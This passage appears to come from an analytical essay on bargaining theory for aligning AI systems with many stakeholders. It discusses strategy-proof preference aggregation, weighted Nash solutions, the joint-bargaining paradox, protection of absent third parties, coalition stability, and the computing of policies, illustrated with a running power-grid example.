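*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids the voting theorem by considering a model that faces a stream of two-way choices. Every participant counts as a vote for one side of each choice, and extra support for a side can never hurt it. Exaggerating a preference gains nothing because only its direction counts. One version answers each question as a randomly drawn participant would. Developers could, at least approximately, train a single model whose varying answers give every participant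 the same expected welfare as that draw.

However, such rules ignore how strongly people feel. If a few people care intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, the random draw usually follows the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of total welfare has no upper limit. The loss was limited in their four sets of real judgments about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, but some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers did worse under the strategy-proof rule than under a model that chose at random. The loss could be larger in a bargain between governments, where a minority may care intensely about its own security.

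Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF becomes strategy-proof if labelers always answer consistently and the model later faces the same mix of questions that they answered. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recounts the opposing argument of other researchers, who conclude that ordinary RLHF gives labelers a reason to lie because it in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points according to rank. Under that rule, voters can help their favourite by ranking a strong rival last. The conclusions differ mainly because a system that picks the best of many answers gives labelers opportunities to gain by lying that a vote on two answers does not.

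Lies about facts are easier to handle than lies about values if someone can check the facts later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers workers who tell a navigation service which statements about traffic they believe. Road sensors later show who was right, and the service gives more weight to the workers who were accurate. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is then the best way to gain influence, without any payments, and that the average loss compared with always trusting the most accurate worker shrinks towards zero over time. An OAA could score the stakeholders' world models this way if its policies lasted one week, but not if they lasted decades. It also could not check how much the operator really values Q, because no sensor can measure that.

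People can also misreport their preferences unintentionally. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labelers have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. In the data they examined, removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. If the operator on the grid made an error of similar size, mistakenly undervaluing Q by 13 per cent of its 12-point scale, the households would get about 3.2 instead of 4. A strategy-proof rule couldn't correct this error, because it only removes the incentive to lie.

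## Theory of unequal bargaining power

A stakeholder can also get a better deal without lying, by having more bargaining power than the others. This power can come from at least three advantages: a better fallback if the talks fail, a larger *bargaining weight* under the rule, or control over which policies the solver considers. Each advantage calls for a different response, and it is often impossible to tell from the deal alone which one produced it.

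### One deal, several causes

In the second grid example, policies P, Q and R are worth (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 5) to the operator and the households. With equal weights and fallbacks of 0, Nash's solution is Q. The operator has several ways to improve on Q, and they all lead to the same deal.

| The operator's advantage | Nash outcome | Outcome if every policy's payoffs double |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 4) | (12, 8) |
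| A bargaining weight of 2/3 | (8, 2.67) | (16, 5.33) |
| A contract worth 4 if the talks fail | (8, 2.67) | (14, 6.67) |
| A false claim to such a contract | (8, 2.67) | (14, 6.67) |
| A new policy worth (8, 2.67) replaces Q on the list | (8, 2.67) | (16, 5.33) |

An auditor who saw only the deal couldn't tell whether to lower a weight, demand to see a contract or ask the training team what happened to Q. Repeating the calculation with higher stakes would distinguish the effect of the weight from that of the contract, but it wouldn't show whether the contract was real.

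The last column also shows that the fallback contract matters less when the policies are worth more, because it is a fixed claim, while a weight takes the same proportion of the gain whatever its size. If a very capable AI system makes everyone's possible gains much larger than what they have now, the choice of weights will probably matter more than most differences in fallback.

An operator with both the contract and the larger weight gets 9.33, and the households get 1.78. If the designers gave the operator the larger weight because it had the contract, they have counted the contract twice. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (2020), a paper on patent licences, separates the weight from the disagreement payoffs. The weight determines how the patent owner and the licensee share the surplus from the deal. It reflects each side's view of its own strength and the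 other's, which may be unrelated to the disagreement payoffs.

### The weighted Nash product

The weighted Nash solution chooses the feasible outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

where the weights w₁, …, wₙ are positive and add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Nash solution. The weight has to be an exponent because multiplying somebody's gain by a constant multiplies every product by the same constant and leaves the choice unchanged.

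If both fallbacks are 0 and the operator's weight w is at least 1/2, the operator gets 12w and the households get 8(1 − w). A weight of 2/3 therefore gives (8, 2.67). When w is between 0.2 and 0.5, the solution stays at the corner, Q, so the households get only 4 even with four times the operator's weight.

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that the two-party rules satisfying all of Nash's axioms except symmetry are the weighted solutions. In Nash's proof, symmetry selects the midpoint of a straight line on which the two utilities sum to a constant. Without symmetry, the rule may choose another point on that line, such as two thirds of the way along. Independence of utility scale and independence of irrelevant alternatives then extend the same proportions to every other problem, so the division of one simple surplus determines the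 weights everywhere.

Kalai also proved that the weighted solutions are exactly the ones that come from copying the parties and applying the symmetric rule. Giving the operator a weight of 2/3 is equivalent to having two identical operators and one household representative, all with equal weight. The product is then about 171 (8 × 8 × 2.67) at the weighted outcome and 144 (6 × 6 × 4) at Q. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) uses the same reduction for any number of parties.

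The axioms do not determine the weights. For any Pareto-optimal outcome between P and R on the grid, some choice of weights makes the solver pick it. A developer could therefore run a provably correct Nash solver, publish the proof, and still get whichever efficient policy it wanted by setting the weights.

### Weights from patience and risk

Economists have tried to derive bargaining weights from the conditions of the talks. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) derives Nash's solution from two versions of the alternating-offers game. In one, the parties settle because they dislike waiting, and in the other because the talks might break down.

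In the version with waiting, a party accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much as refusing and making its own offer next time. Each proposer therefore offers exactly that minimum, and a party that loses a lot from delay accepts little. Suppose the operator's utility from a deal falls by 5 per cent for each year of delay and the households' by 10 per cent. As the time between offers shrinks, the weights become inversely proportional to these rates, which gives the operator 2/3 and the households 1/3. The outcome is (8, 2.67) again, this time because the operator loses less from delay.

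A risk of breakdown makes the weights more equal. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of this work, gives each party a weight proportional to 1/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which outside events end the talks and ρ is the party's rate of impatience. With a 20 per cent yearly risk that the talks end and leave both sides with 0, the operator's weight falls to 55 per cent and the outcome is about (6.55, 3.64). If the risk is much larger than either party's impatience, the weights are practically equal. Parties who think a catastrophe could end their negotiations are in roughly this position.

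The survey also distinguishes the disagreement point from an *outside option*. The disagreement point is what the parties get during an impasse or after a breakdown, such as what each side lives on during a strike over pay. An outside option, such as a job elsewhere, is something a party can have only by leaving the negotiation, and it matters only if it is worth more than the deal. If the operator's contract is an outside option, a contract worth 4 shouldn't affect the outcome, because the operator already gets 6 from Q. A contract worth 7 would raise the operator's payoff to exactly 7 and leave the households with 3.33.

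This result depends on the details of the model. It assumes a party must hear a last offer before leaving, and the survey describes a variant, suggested by telephone deals, in which several outcomes are possible. Binmore and colleagues also found it "worrying" that Harsanyi and Selten had reached very different conclusions about outside options from a similar model.

Using patience to set the weights for an AI policy would have further problems. If each side loses a fixed sum for every round of delay, instead of a percentage, the side that loses less can take the whole surplus, however small the difference. With three parties who take turns to propose, any division can be an equilibrium unless they are very impatient, so the theory can't single out a division for a group of dozens. Patience is also a poor reason to give a party more influence, because a company with large reserves can wait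 longer than a sick person who needs a treatment that the AI might discover. Binmore and colleagues say that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute.

Other explanations of unequal weights are no better guides to fairness. Dias and Vetschera (2019) derive the weights from the negotiators' confidence. In an automated negotiation, the party with the more capable AI agent might have the advantage.

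### Weights that somebody chooses

The designers could instead set the weights by rule. The main options are to base them on population, contribution, exposure to harm, or the decision of an assembly or elected body.

Population is the obvious choice of weight for anyone who thinks that people matter equally and organisations matter only through them. It is also fairly easy to check. But large differences in population can leave small parties with almost nothing. If the households have 99 per cent of the weight, the operator gets 0.3 and the households get 4.95, and an operator that could get more without a deal would refuse. A country of a few hundred thousand people would be in a similar position when bargaining with India. Companies have no population in the ordinary sense, and counting their employees, shareholders or customers would give very different weights.

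Weights based on contribution would reward the parties that bring chips, electricity, data or engineers, which gives them a reason to bring more. But if the project needs both chips and electricity, each supplier can truthfully say that nothing would happen without it, so the facts alone don't determine how much each contributed. A party that can contribute a lot can usually also withhold a lot, and its fallback may already reflect this. Contribution is also closely related to wealth, so these weights would mostly favour parties that were rich before the bargain.

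Weighting parties by their exposure to harm tends to have the opposite effect. A community living beside a risky installation would get more influence than an investor on another continent. Such weights could also correct a fault in Nash's solution when the disagreement point is a disaster. With a disagreement point of (−24, −24), equal weights select P, which leaves the households with 0. Raising the households' weight from 50 to 58 per cent is enough to restore Q.

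The same example shows that small changes in weight have large effects. From that baseline, each percentage point of weight between those two figures is worth 0.72 to the operator, six times as much as on the same part of the edge when the fallbacks are 0. The parties would therefore argue hard over a few points, and each could exaggerate its exposure. Against a specific harm, such as blackouts, a minimum standard that every policy must meet protects people more directly than a larger share of influence.

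The advantage of the citizens' assemblies and elected representatives that Dalrymple mentioned is that people accountable to the public would set the weights, and they can consider population, need and expertise together. But somebody must decide who sits in the assembly and how it votes, and a bargain among its members could reproduce the same inequalities.

Votes are also an unreliable measure of influence. If three blocs have 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes, any two of them form a majority, so the smallest bloc is as useful a partner as the others. In *Bargaining in weighted majority games*, Montero finds the exact condition under which each party's expected payoff is proportional to its votes in a standard model of legislative bargaining. The condition held for about 60 per cent of the real vote distributions she checked in European parliaments. An assembly that wants to give a group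 10 per cent of the influence might therefore need to give it more or less than 10 per cent of the votes. This also applies to the weighted-majority vote on deploying a policy.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

All these schemes take the list of parties as given, but parties can merge or split. If three equal parties divide one unit by Nash's solution, each gets a third. If two of them merge and bargain as one, the merged party gets half, which leaves each of its members with a quarter, 25% less than before. If instead one of the three splits into two equal bargainers, each of the four parties gets a quarter, so the two new parties together get half.

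Two parties that merge into a single bargainer can end up with less than if they had bargained separately. John Harsanyi described this in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox. It seems odd because people usually form unions and alliances to become stronger. It happens because everyone in a Nash bargain has to agree before anyone gains anything. Each party therefore has a veto, and two parties that merge give up one of their two vetoes.

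Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. They confirm that joining a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where only the whole group can produce a surplus, but can be profitable in other situations. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, they give the example of cable companies that negotiate with broadcasters in two separate markets and can gain bargaining power by merging. Two hospital systems that buy from the same AI developer under separate contracts might also benefit from forming a coalition.

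Under the paradox, a stakeholder could gain by splitting into several when an AI policy needs everybody's consent. If China, the United States and the European Union are dividing a fixed amount of computing time, the EU gets a third as one stakeholder, but its 27 member states together get 27/29, or 93 per cent, if they bargain separately. A company could do the same by registering subsidiaries. On the grid, an operator that appears as two companies with identical interests gets the (8, 2.67) deal, and one that appears as nine gets 10.8 and leaves the households 0.8. The households gain nothing from splitting into two communities, because the solution stays at Q.

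Weights can remove the incentive if a merged party keeps the combined weight of its members. In the three-party example, the pair would have a weight of 2/3 and get 2/3 of the unit, the same total its members got separately. Treutlein uses such weights for agents of uncertain type, so that dividing one type into two identical ones doesn't change the outcome.

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, show that this is one case in a larger family. From a set of axioms for groups, they derive solutions in which a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, for some constant α ≥ 0. The value of α determines whether the pair gains by merging.

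| α | Share of the merged pair | Share per member | Effect of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Loss |
| 1/2 | 0.59 | 0.29 | Smaller loss |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | None |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Gain |

Weights proportional to population correspond to α = 1, the only value at which nobody gains by reorganising. A designer who wanted to protect small parties might prefer α = 1/2. If the households outnumber the operator's members by 99 to 1, setting α = 1/2 would reduce the households' weight from 99 to 91 per cent and raise the operator's utility from 0.3 to 2.74. But it would also restore part of the reward for splitting. The designer has to choose between protecting small parties and removing the incentive for large parties to pose as several small ones, unless some authority can decide which parties are really separate.

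*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2012) derives weights based on coalition size from a model of the negotiations. Every individual has the same chance of making a proposal and keeps that chance after joining a coalition, so larger coalitions propose more often. The paradox then disappears in *convex games*, where a newcomer adds at least as much value to a coalition as to any smaller coalition within it.

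Population weights therefore correct the calculation, and subsidiaries without members of their own would gain nothing by registering. But the weights depend on an accurate count. An employee of the operator who lives in one of the households could be counted on both sides, and somebody who belongs to a country, a church and a trade union could be counted three times. The designers could divide each person's weight among the organisations that represent them, but they would need to know which organisations each person belongs to.

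A correct total for a group also doesn't ensure that its members benefit. In *Group Bargaining*, Yoo and Sethi model two countries negotiating a treaty that creates winners and losers inside each of them. How a country makes its own decision affects its power over the other country and the inequality among its people. A government that represents 50 million citizens gains weight from their number even if it ignores most of them.

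### Should weights follow real power?

One argument for giving strong parties larger weights is that they will otherwise leave. József Sákovics and a co-author base a theory of bargaining among any number of parties on this argument. In their theory, the agreement depends on how open conflict would end if the parties failed to agree. They connect each party's power to a bias in the *social welfare function*, the formula that ranks outcomes for the whole group. A rule that follows power thus selects the same outcomes as one that gives more weight to the strong party's welfare. Powell's *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996) extends Rubinstein's game with the option of imposing a settlement by legal, military or political means, which involves some loss.

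Suppose the operator could try to seize control of the grid. It would have a 75 per cent chance of succeeding and running P; if it failed, the households would run R. The attempt lowers the operator's payoff by 2 either way, so its expected payoff is 7. It has no reason to accept Q, which gives it 6, and a solver that leaves out this option will produce a deal that doesn't last.

But stability requires only that the operator get at least 7, which gives the households 3.33. If the operator's weight matched its 75 per cent chance of winning, it would get 9 and the households 2, although it would accept the deal without the extra 2 units. The solver could keep equal weights and exclude every outcome that gives the operator less than 7, which is also how the alternating-offers model treats an outside option. This answers much of the argument for unequal weights, because a strong party stays in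 the agreement for the total it gets, and a minimum secures that total while taking less from the other side than a larger weight would.

There is still a case for offering more than the minimum. Nobody knows the exact odds of a takeover, and an operator that puts its chance at 90 per cent expects 8.8. Its power may also grow during a policy that lasts for decades. A margin of safety is sensible, but its size should depend on how uncertain the forecast is. Any rule that rewards power also gives the parties a reason to acquire more, much as Nash's threat game rewards them for making threats.

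The fairness argument is that giving stronger parties larger weights would build existing inequality into the policy and then increase it. Suppose half of what the operator gets from each bargain becomes its fallback in the next, because it keeps the equipment and expertise, while the households' fallback stays at 0. With equal weights, the operator gets 6 in the first bargain, 7.5 in the second and about 7.9 in the third, approaching 8. With a weight of 2/3, it starts at 8 and approaches 9.6, while the households' utility falls towards 1.6. Frequent renegotiation doesn't fix this, because each new bargain starts from the results of the last.

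Someone who favours realistic weights can reply that a fair deal does not help the households if the operator rejects it. This argument is strong when the operator has a good alternative, but much weaker when every party expects disaster without a deal, because even the strong parties will then accept almost any terms. In a bargaining model by the economist Rasmusen, whoever has the larger share also has more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to be tough, which leads to equal shares. If the parties really fear a breakdown, the designers have little need to win the strong parties' consent with larger weights, and can base the weights on other things, such as the number of people each stakeholder represents.

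## Theory of parties left out of the agreement

A bargaining solver counts gains and losses only for the parties on its list, so a deal can please every signatory and still harm other people. For example, an AI policy could badly harm future generations, who can't retaliate. Separately, powerful outsiders can undo the deal by building their own system, and members can undo it by leaving together. A rich AI company could wreck an agreement even if the agreement does it no harm.

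### A third party on the grid

In the second grid example, suppose the power stations used under P and Q pollute a neighbouring region, C, while R buys clean power from C.

| Outcome | Operator A | Households B | Neighbours C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 12 | 0 | −3 |
| Policy Q | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| Policy R | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The operator and the households choose Q, and C loses 3. A test for Pareto optimality wouldn't help C even if it included C's utilities, because any change from Q that helps C hurts the operator or the households.

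If C joins as a third party with equal weight, the solver maximises the product of three gains, which rules out any outcome that leaves C below 0. The Nash solution becomes a lottery that selects P about 21 per cent of the time and R about 79 per cent, worth about (2.54, 3.94, 1.73). The lottery no longer includes Q, which harms C as much as P does but earns the operator only half as much.

The operator bears almost all of the loss from including C. Its utility falls by 3.46, while the households lose only 0.06 because R is their favourite policy too. An operator with influence over the list of stakeholders would therefore try hard to keep C off it, and the households would have no reason of their own to object. If the utilities were money and the parties could pay each other, they would run P with or without C, and including C would reduce the operator's and the households' shares equally,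 from 6 each to 3 each.

C's 1.73 is only an average. The draw still selects P about one time in five, and C then loses 3.

### People who cannot speak for themselves

C could send a negotiator, but many of the people and animals that an AI policy affects could not, including the future people whom Kolly and Segerie list as possible stakeholders. Parties are absent for different reasons, and what would help them depends on the reason.

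Future people can't say what they want, and the policy may determine which of them are born. Nash's solution subtracts each party's fallback, the utility it would get without an agreement, from its utility under the agreement, but someone who would exist only under the policy has no fallback to subtract. A representative would have to speak for a role, such as whoever lives in the region in 2100, rather than for particular individuals.

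Children will live with a policy's results longest, and they can say what they want now but not always what will matter to them at forty. Their parents share some of their interests but might accept cheap power now in exchange for pollution later. Children will eventually be able to object, so a policy that expires after a few years protects them better than one that lasts for decades. People have to infer animals' interests from behaviour and physiology, and animals will never be able to correct a mistaken account of them.

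People without a state or an organisation can say what they want as well as anyone. They are absent only because the admission rule is limited to governments, companies and associations. The best remedy is to let them take part in the bargaining, for example through delegates they elect.

For the others, designers could appoint a *proxy* to bargain for the absent party with some weight, impose a hard constraint against harming outsiders, or guarantee everyone a fixed minimum. The table applies each method to C. With a constraint or a minimum, only the operator and the households bargain.

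| Arrangement | Operator | Households | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection for C | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| C must get at least 0 on average | 4.88 | 3.25 | 0 |
| Proxy with 1% of the total weight | 4.83 | 3.22 | 0.13 |
| Proxy with 10% of the total weight | 4.10 | 3.29 | 0.95 |
| Everyone must get at least 1 on average | 4 | 3.33 | 1 |
| Proxy with a third of the total weight | 2.54 | 3.94 | 1.73 |
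| No policy that harms C may enter the draw | 0 | 5 | 3 |

### Proxies, constraints and minimums

A proxy with only 1 per cent of the weight raises C's payoff from −3 to 0.13. Nash's solution requires every party to gain something, so being included protects a party from harm more than a large weight does. This partly answers the worry that weights based on population could give future people's proxies nearly everything, since future people may vastly outnumber the living. A small fixed weight prevents that and still protects future people from being worse off than with no agreement.

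The harder objection is that the proxy might serve itself. Future people can't dismiss a representative who trades away their interests. A proxy could also ask for too much. If C's proxy falsely claimed that C would get 1 without a deal, the outcome would move to about (1.81, 4.25, 2.10), and the operator would again bear most of the loss. Designers could appoint several proxies who don't depend on any stakeholder for their jobs, and publish what each of them claims. That should catch crude betrayals, though it can't show what people in 2100 will want. Each extra proxy also adds a veto, so if one represents a group that loses under every available policy, there would be no policy for the solver to choose.

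Setting a hard constraint requires less knowledge of what absent parties want. Dalrymple hoped people could find a set of understandable features of the world's future that would make existential safety likely if they all stayed near zero. Kolly and Segerie report that he compared this to protecting hearing, which someone can do by keeping sound below 80 decibels, even if they don't understand music. Similarly, a limit on radiation or poison would protect people whose preferences nobody can predict.

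Dalrymple wanted to express most of these limits through *Markov blankets*, statistical boundaries between a thing and its surroundings, so that a violation would be an intrusion across such a boundary. Animals have these boundaries as much as people do. But one limit Kolly and Segerie describe is respect for the boundaries of "existing entities", which wouldn't cover people not yet born. Dalrymple also planned an initial period, while the system builds infrastructure, in which only the effects of its own actions would count. During that period, outsiders would get no relief from harms already under way.

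The main objection to constraints is that they either give outsiders too little or rule out too much. If the constraint only requires that C get 0 on average, the solver picks a lottery with about a 31 per cent chance of P, 19 per cent of Q and 50 per cent of R. C gets no share of the gains and has an even chance of losing 3. If the lottery can't include any harmful policy, only R remains, and the operator gains nothing by signing. A defender can reply that the list of policies isn't fixed. Once the constraint is in place, training can search for a version of Q with cleaner power stations, and the constraint can apply only to severe harms. This is a good reply where such policies exist, but nobody knows beforehand whether they do.

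A fixed minimum gives everyone a share without requiring anyone to negotiate for the absent. The grid can give all three parties up to 2 each on average. Dalrymple's minimum, everyone's previous standard of living, would do little for a refugee in a camp or a hen in a cage, whose previous standard was terrible, and it has no meaning for someone who has not been born. An absolute standard for food, safety and shelter would avoid this problem for humans, but people would argue over its level. Animals would need separate standards.

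The safest arrangement for those who can't speak for themselves is probably a hard constraint against severe harm, plus a proxy with a small weight. The constraint still works if the proxy is dishonest, and the proxy can ask for benefits that the constraint doesn't provide. Related laboratory experiments test how bargainers treat a third person who has no power over them.

### Groups that would leave together

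Nash's solution ensures that no party does worse than it would without an agreement, but some parties may do better by making a deal without the others. If the operator and the households can run the grid without C's consent, they can both gain by abandoning the three-party deal and choosing Q.

A coalition *blocks* an outcome if it could give each of its members more by acting without the others. The *core* is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition blocks.

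Treutlein gives an example in which Nash's solution is outside the core. Agents 1 and 2 can each produce 3 for themselves, 2.5 for each of the two, or 2 for each of the three agents. Agent 3 can produce 3 for itself or 0.5 for each of the others. If all three act selfishly, each gets 3. Nash's solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, so agent 3 gets the most while doing nothing for the others. Agents 1 and 2 would do better by leaving together, since they would then get 5 each.

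The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is unstable here for the same reason. Both rules treat agent 3's consent as essential, but agents 1 and 2 don't need it. The outcome (5, 5, 3) is in the core and gives agent 3 only what it could get alone.

Treutlein notes that Nash's solution always lies in the core if the disagreement point does. But the core may be empty, depending on what a party expects the others to do without it. In another of his examples, the agents get 5, 5 and 15 by acting selfishly, because agent 3 benefits from the separate projects of the other two. Agents 1 and 2 could instead work on a shared goal, which would give them 8 each and leave agent 3 with 5. No feasible outcome gives 8 each to agents 1 and 2 and 15 to agent 3.

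Treutlein proposed a fallback that excludes threats but allows for the other agents cooperating against an agent's interests. He proves that a stable outcome always exists under this fallback, assuming that each agent's utility is the sum of what all the agents produce for it. In the example, agent 3 can then no longer count on 15, so a stable outcome does not rule out the harm that C suffers on the grid.

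### The coalitional Nash solution

Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend Nash's theory to groups that can walk out. Their *coalitional Nash solution* works in two steps:

1. Remove every outcome that some coalition would block.
2. From the remaining outcomes, choose the one with the largest product of gains over the individual fallbacks.

A better fallback for one party usually changes the outcome, but a better alternative for a coalition changes it only when the coalition would otherwise leave. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes rules that derive payoffs from imaginary contests in which all the parties split into two camps. Under these rules, each camp's strength matters even if nobody wants to leave.

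Vohra and Ray derive their solution from versions of Nash's axioms and a new *expansion axiom*. Suppose the rule accepts x when the only choices are x and y and no coalition blocks either. The axiom requires that the rule still accept x after some increase in the parties' payoffs, by the same factors in x and y, while the coalitions' threats don't grow. This excludes rules that subtract a coalition's threats as Nash's solution subtracts fallbacks.

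Vohra and Ray also ask which threats a coalition could credibly make. They assume that a group that leaves will divide its gains by the same rule, and that its division must also prevent further departures. On the grid, the operator and the households would choose Q if they left together. To keep them from leaving, the three-party deal only has to give the operator at least 6 or the households at least 4. A lottery with a 20 per cent chance of P and an 80 per cent chance of R gives the households 4. It is worth (2.4, 4, 1.8), compared with (2.54, 3.94, 1.73) before. The households no longer gain by leaving, and the operator can't leave without them.

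The easiest way to hold the group together is to satisfy the households, so the operator ends up with less than it had under the ordinary Nash solution. C gains slightly, but the solver still measures its gains from 0, even though C would get −3 if the other two went ahead without it. If the solver measured them from −3, the outcome would be (3, 4, 1).

The size of the adjustment needed depends on how a departing group is assumed to divide its gains. The operator could offer the households a coin toss between Q and R, worth 3 to the operator and 4.5 to the households, and both would prefer that to staying. Vohra and Ray don't count this as a credible threat because the pair would choose Q if they bargained on their own. If the pair could commit to any division, the best unblocked outcome would be about (1.46, 4.76, 1.54). The smaller adjustment is enough only if the parties expect each other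 to follow the rule after they leave.

The same assumption can produce a stable deal when the core is empty. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, three parties can share 1 if they all agree, and any two can share 0.8 without the third. The core is empty because every pair would need at least 0.8 to not gain by leaving, which would require a total of 1.2. But a pair that left would split its 0.8 equally, so two parties who already have 0.4 each would not gain by leaving. The coalitional Nash solution gives two parties 0.4 each and the third 0.2. It does not determine which party gets 0.2.

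Vohra and Ray prove that an efficient, stable deal of this kind always exists if the parties can transfer utility, keep the same relative weights in every coalition, and can together do at least as well as any two separate groups. The result doesn't hold when a coalition's actions affect outsiders, as they usually would with AI.

### When leaving pays

Three of Vohra and Ray's examples show why the effects on outsiders matter. In the first, three countries control pollution, and each unit of clean-up benefits every country equally. The table gives the payoffs when the countries are identical and each would clean up one unit by itself.

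| Agreement | Country outside it | Each country inside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.67 | – | 8 |
| Two countries | 3.50 | 2.89 | 9.27 |
| All three | – | 3.46 | 10.39 |

A country that leaves the full agreement gains about 1 per cent, because the other two still do better together than apart and continue to clean up. The full agreement has the highest total, but it fails because each country would need at least 3.50 to stay and the total is too small for all three to get that much.

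In a research race, by contrast, an agreement can hurt the firms left out of it. Three firms compete for one prize, and firms that pool their research become more productive. If the benefit of pooling is large enough, two firms that pool can expect more than two thirds of the prize between them, which leaves the other firm with less than one third. A partnership of all three then survives only if it gives two members a larger share than the third member, even if all three firms are identical.

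In the third example, firms form a cartel to keep prices high. If three identical firms could earn 100 together, each would get about 33. A firm that left would earn 44 if the other two stayed together, but those two would get only 22 each, and they could earn 25 each by separating. The departing firm would then earn 25 as well, so it stays. A coalition over AI policy could copy this by agreeing to dissolve if anyone left, but its members would have to keep that promise even when continuing without the defector was better for them.

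Agreements on AI could resemble either the pollution case or the research race. A developer that stays out of an agreement to be cautious benefits from the others' caution while it catches up, but one that stays out of a pooled research project may fall too far behind to recover. In Vohra and Ray's main model, a breakaway group can't join forces with parties outside its former coalition, although their supplementary notes consider outside threats. This limitation matters for AI because a state that left one alliance might well take its chips and engineers to a rival.

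### What an "implementation-adequate" coalition requires

Dalrymple's 2022 proposal depends on an "implementation-adequate coalition" whose members must all gain from switching to his strategy, but he doesn't say who would have to belong to it. The members would need the computing power, talent and legal authority to build and deploy the system, and verification methods would have to become feasible soon enough for the switch to be worthwhile. Since the strategy is meant to end the acute risk period, the members would also need a way to keep a rival from causing a catastrophe first.

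The coalition has to be large because it must hold back rivals. According to Kolly and Segerie, major laboratories would have to agree to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and the plan could fail quickly if some of them refused. A later review under their post calls international coordination "an even bigger bottleneck than I thought". Gabin Kolly argued in a comment that the formal models probably shouldn't be public, since someone might steal them, but acknowledged that secrecy would make international cooperation harder. An excluded government that can't inspect the world model has little reason to believe the policy won't harm it.

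An outsider has reason to build a rival system if it expects more from building than from living under the coalition's policy. On the grid, suppose C could install its own controller, which reduced its loss under Q from 3 to 1 but lowered the payoffs of the operator and the households by 2 each. C's threat to build would be credible because building leaves it better off, and the outcome would be (4, 2, −1). The operator and the households would both do better by guaranteeing C an average of at least 0, which gives them 4.88 and 3.25. Protecting outsiders can therefore be in the coalition's interest, but only when those outsiders can build a rival system.

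Other outsiders would build a rival system because they expect to win. Suppose a state gets 3 under the coalition's policy. If it builds and there is no disaster, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting 12 and otherwise gets 0. If there is a disaster, it loses 60. It builds if it puts the chance of disaster below about 6 per cent. Raising its share from 3 to 5 lowers that threshold to about 3 per cent, so a better offer wins over states that are moderately worried but not those that see almost no danger. Delay makes this worse because an outsider's chance of winning rises while the coalition's members hold back, and Kolly and Segerie expect the plan to be expensive and slow.

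*The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers this problem for a more drastic proposal, an international halt to superintelligence development. It predicts that some powerful states and companies will be openly hostile and that some of them can't be deterred. The coalition would therefore have to make building superintelligence impossible by controlling exports of chips and chip-making equipment, monitoring how people use computing power, offering inducements, and threatening enforcement.

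MIRI argues that rivals can unite against a serious enough threat, as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. Its examples are all alliances that formed, so they can't show how often rivals fail to unite. These alliances also fought a visible, external enemy, and MIRI concedes that the threat from AI isn't external in that way. It adds that such coalitions last only as long as the threat, while the halt it proposes might have to last for decades.

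Admitting more parties would reduce the number of rivals, but each new member brings another veto and leaves less for the others. Enforcement avoids these problems, but a coalition strong enough to stop every rival no longer has a strategic reason to care how its policy affects outsiders. The neighbours on the grid would then return to −3 unless a hard constraint or a proxy protected them.

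## Simulations and computed policies

Once a coalition has settled its membership, weights and disagreement point, someone must compute a policy. Engineers already do this for small systems, such as charging stations for electric cars. The computation introduces errors that bargaining theory does not cover, and stakeholders with different world models may in effect have agreed to a bet on whose model is right.

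### From training runs to a bargain

The usual method has four steps.

1. Give each stakeholder's utility a weight, train a policy to maximise the weighted sum, and repeat with other weights.
2. Discard any policy that another one beats for everybody. The remaining policies, and lotteries over them, approximate the *Pareto frontier*, the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes.
3. Run each policy many times in the world model and average each stakeholder's utility.
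4. Subtract the fallbacks and search for the policy or lottery with the largest Nash product.

Stolwijk, Fernández-Zapico and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Electric Vehicle Charging Strategies at Energy Hubs with Justice-informed Profit Distribution*, trace a frontier this way for a charging station with solar panels and a battery. Their controller minimises a mixture of financial cost and greenhouse-gas emissions, and they vary the weight on emissions from 0 to 1. Software can solve their formulation exactly, so every point is a true optimum of their model, which reinforcement learning would not guarantee.

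The choice of weights is one source of error. In the second grid example, policies P, Q and R are worth (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 5) to the operator and the households. Training finds Q only when the households' weight is between 1.5 and 6 times the operator's, so developers who tried ratios of 1 and 9 would find P and R but not Q. The solver would then choose a fair coin toss between P and R, worth (6, 2.5) on average, which gives the households 1.5 less than Q would.

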